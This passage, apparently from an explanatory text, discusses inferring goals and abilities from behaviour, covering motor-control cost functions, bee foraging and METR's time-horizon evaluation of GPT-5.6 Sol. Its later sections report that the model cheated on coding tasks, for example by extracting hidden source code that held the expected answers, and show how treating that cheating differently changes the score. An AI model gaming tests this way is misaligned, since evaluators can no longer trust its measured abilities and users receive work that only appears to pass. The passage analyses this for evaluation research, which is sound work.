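Körding and Wolpert varied how skewed the errors were and recorded where people aimed on average. From this they worked out the penalty that people implicitly assigned to errors of each size. The penalty grew roughly as the square of the error for small errors, but more slowly for large ones. Rare, very large errors therefore affected people's aim less than a squared-error penalty would predict.

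Later studies don't all agree. Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, note that some found a cost that grows more slowly than the square of the error, while others found that squared error fitted best. In their experiments, the criterion depended on the feedback people received. Participants reached for a target with their hand hidden, while a computer shifted the cursor sideways by amounts drawn from a skewed distribution. Those who saw where the cursor landed corrected for the mean shift, while those who learned only whether they had hit the target corrected for the most common shift, which gives the most hits.

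Participants who received both kinds of feedback also corrected for the mean. They kept missing, although the researchers had told them to hit the target and paid them 2 Canadian cents for each hit. Either they cared more about being close than about hitting, or they wanted to hit and the way they learned from visible errors prevented them. Where they aimed fits both explanations, so this is again the problem of separating goals from flaws in planning. The instructions and payments make the second explanation more plausible, but that evidence comes from the experiment's design, not from how people moved.

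### When is a good fit informative?

One objection to such studies is that some criterion will always fit the behaviour. An observer can give a point for whatever the animal did, as the second planner in the table of three does, and researchers could keep trying formulas until one matched the data. The claim that a bee maximises something is therefore uninformative until the researchers specify what would count against it.

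The bee experiment compared two simple criteria under conditions where their predictions differed greatly. It estimated the bees' energy use without using data on their loads, so those estimates could not be adjusted to fit the behaviour. This made the rate model testable, and its predictions failed. Efficiency predicted the loads better, but that doesn't establish it as the bees' true criterion, and Schmid-Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could test more complex ones.

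A stricter test is to fit a criterion in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* requires criteria to pass this test before they are used to improve models of human movement. If the best-fitting cost function changes whenever the feedback changes, it may describe the task as much as the person.

The observer of the cautious driver can likewise look for a choice that drivers with different candidate objectives would make differently. For example, the observer could let the driver either stay parked or have a fair coin decide between parking and cautious driving. A driver who maximises expected return would choose the coin, while one who maximises CVaR over the worst half of cases would stay parked, as the section on risk measures showed. The observer can learn more from one such choice than from a thousand more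 cautious trips, but only if the driver understands the odds.

### One model, three scores

People who test AI agents also have to infer something hidden from behaviour, but it is usually the agent's abilities rather than its goals. One well-known score, used by METR, is the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a task takes a human when the model is expected to complete it half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the score doesn't measure how long the model can run.

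According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. It then uses the curve to find the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

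The estimate depends on how cheating is treated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at four-hour tasks, with eight honest successes, one successful cheat and one failure. It also makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, four successful cheats and two failures.

| Treatment of cheating | Success at 4 hours | Success at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 80% | 40% | 12 hours |
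| Discarded | 89% | 67% | 32 hours |
| Counts as success | 90% | 80% | 171 hours |

With the cheating discarded, the odds of success are 8 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 2 to 1 on 16-hour tasks. The odds halve each time the task length doubles, so they are even at 32 hours. The two higher horizons are longer than the longest task, so they depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

The real estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed even more. Under its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

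Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that copied the answer might also have been able to work it out. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tricks such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone like the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR adds that the amount of cheating may depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so the score doesn't reflect the model alone.

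### Does the score measure what it is named for?

Psychologists call this the question of construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or programming ability, and a score has construct validity if it measures that quality. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea into research on fair algorithms in a 2021 paper. They divide it into narrower questions, such as whether the test covers all of the quality, whether its results agree with other measures of it, and whether those results predict what they should.

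Many AI benchmarks do poorly on such questions. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found problems in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored abilities. These problems weakened the claims based on those benchmarks. The walking scores for humanoid robots described earlier are another example, since a robot could score well by hopping backwards.

METR checked its result against OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. This counts against the 270-hour figure. METR concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. The evidence isn't entirely independent, since OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

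The best scoring rule depends on what the score is for. A company that plans to let the model write software unsupervised should count cheating as failure, because code that passes only by exploiting the tests is useless to it. A security team that wants to know whether the model could break out of a restricted computer should count exploits as successes, because the team is interested in the model's ability to find them. The 11.3-hour estimate would be of little use to that team, because a run in which the model found a way around the rules counts the same as one in which it achieved nothing.
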